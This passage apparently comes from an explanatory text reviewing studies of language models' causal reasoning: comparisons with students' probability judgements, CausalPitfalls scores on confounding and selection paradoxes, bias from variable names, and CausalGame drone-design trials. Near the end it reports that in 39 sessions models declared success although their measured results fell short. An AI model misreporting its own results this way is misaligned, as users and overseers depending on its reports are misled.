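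In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) told more than 20 models that two independent causes could produce the same effect, asked them for probabilities, and compared their answers with those of 48 students. When the effect was known to have occurred, the students rated one cause only about 10 percentage points less likely if the other was present than if it was absent. For most models, the difference was much larger. When nothing was known about the effect, most models treated the causes as unrelated, while students tended to treat them as associated. Irrelevant text disrupted some models, but asking them to reason step by step often helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers throughout. The task gave no base rates, so there were no exact correct answers. It also didn't require the models to discover the graph.

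Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, did ask models to find problems in data. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 questions about simulated datasets. The table shows scores for the category that tests confounding and selection through Simpson's paradox (the kind of reversal in the earlier drug example) and Berkson's paradox. The models either answered from the raw data or wrote code to analyse it first.

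| Model | Raw data | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 33% |

Across all categories, o4-mini scored 61% from raw data on questions with the most hints, such as the name of the confounder, but 18% on questions with none. With code, the scores were 57% and 33%. The grading may explain part of the gap. Full marks on Berkson's paradox required the model to identify the collider, state the independence assumption, propose a correction such as weighting and conclude that no true association existed, so a short, correct answer to an open question would lose marks.

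Du and colleagues also found that a variable's name could outweigh the data. They gave models identical data about a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. An analyst could check for this by asking again with neutral column names, although the original names also carry real information about which way the arrows point.

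The most recent of these tests, *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also lets models run experiments. A model designs drones and decides which parts to protect, but it can inspect only the drones that return. In one scenario, bad weather destroys some antennas, and a working antenna helps enemies detect the drone. Most of the returning drones therefore have damaged antennas, which tempts the designer to strengthen the antennas, even though this makes the drones easier to detect. Each model could test designs on 200 drones before submitting a final design.

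None of the 30 models reasoned reliably about causes across the 14 scenarios, which also included hidden confounders and measurement error. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved a survival rate of 68%, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Written explanations earned any credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions, so many good designs probably came from trial and error. Larger reasoning budgets did not consistently help. In 39 sessions, models declared success even though their measured survival rate was well below the target. Newer models may do better, but an analyst who uses one to diagnose a dataset should still check its proposed graph against collection records and relabelled examples.
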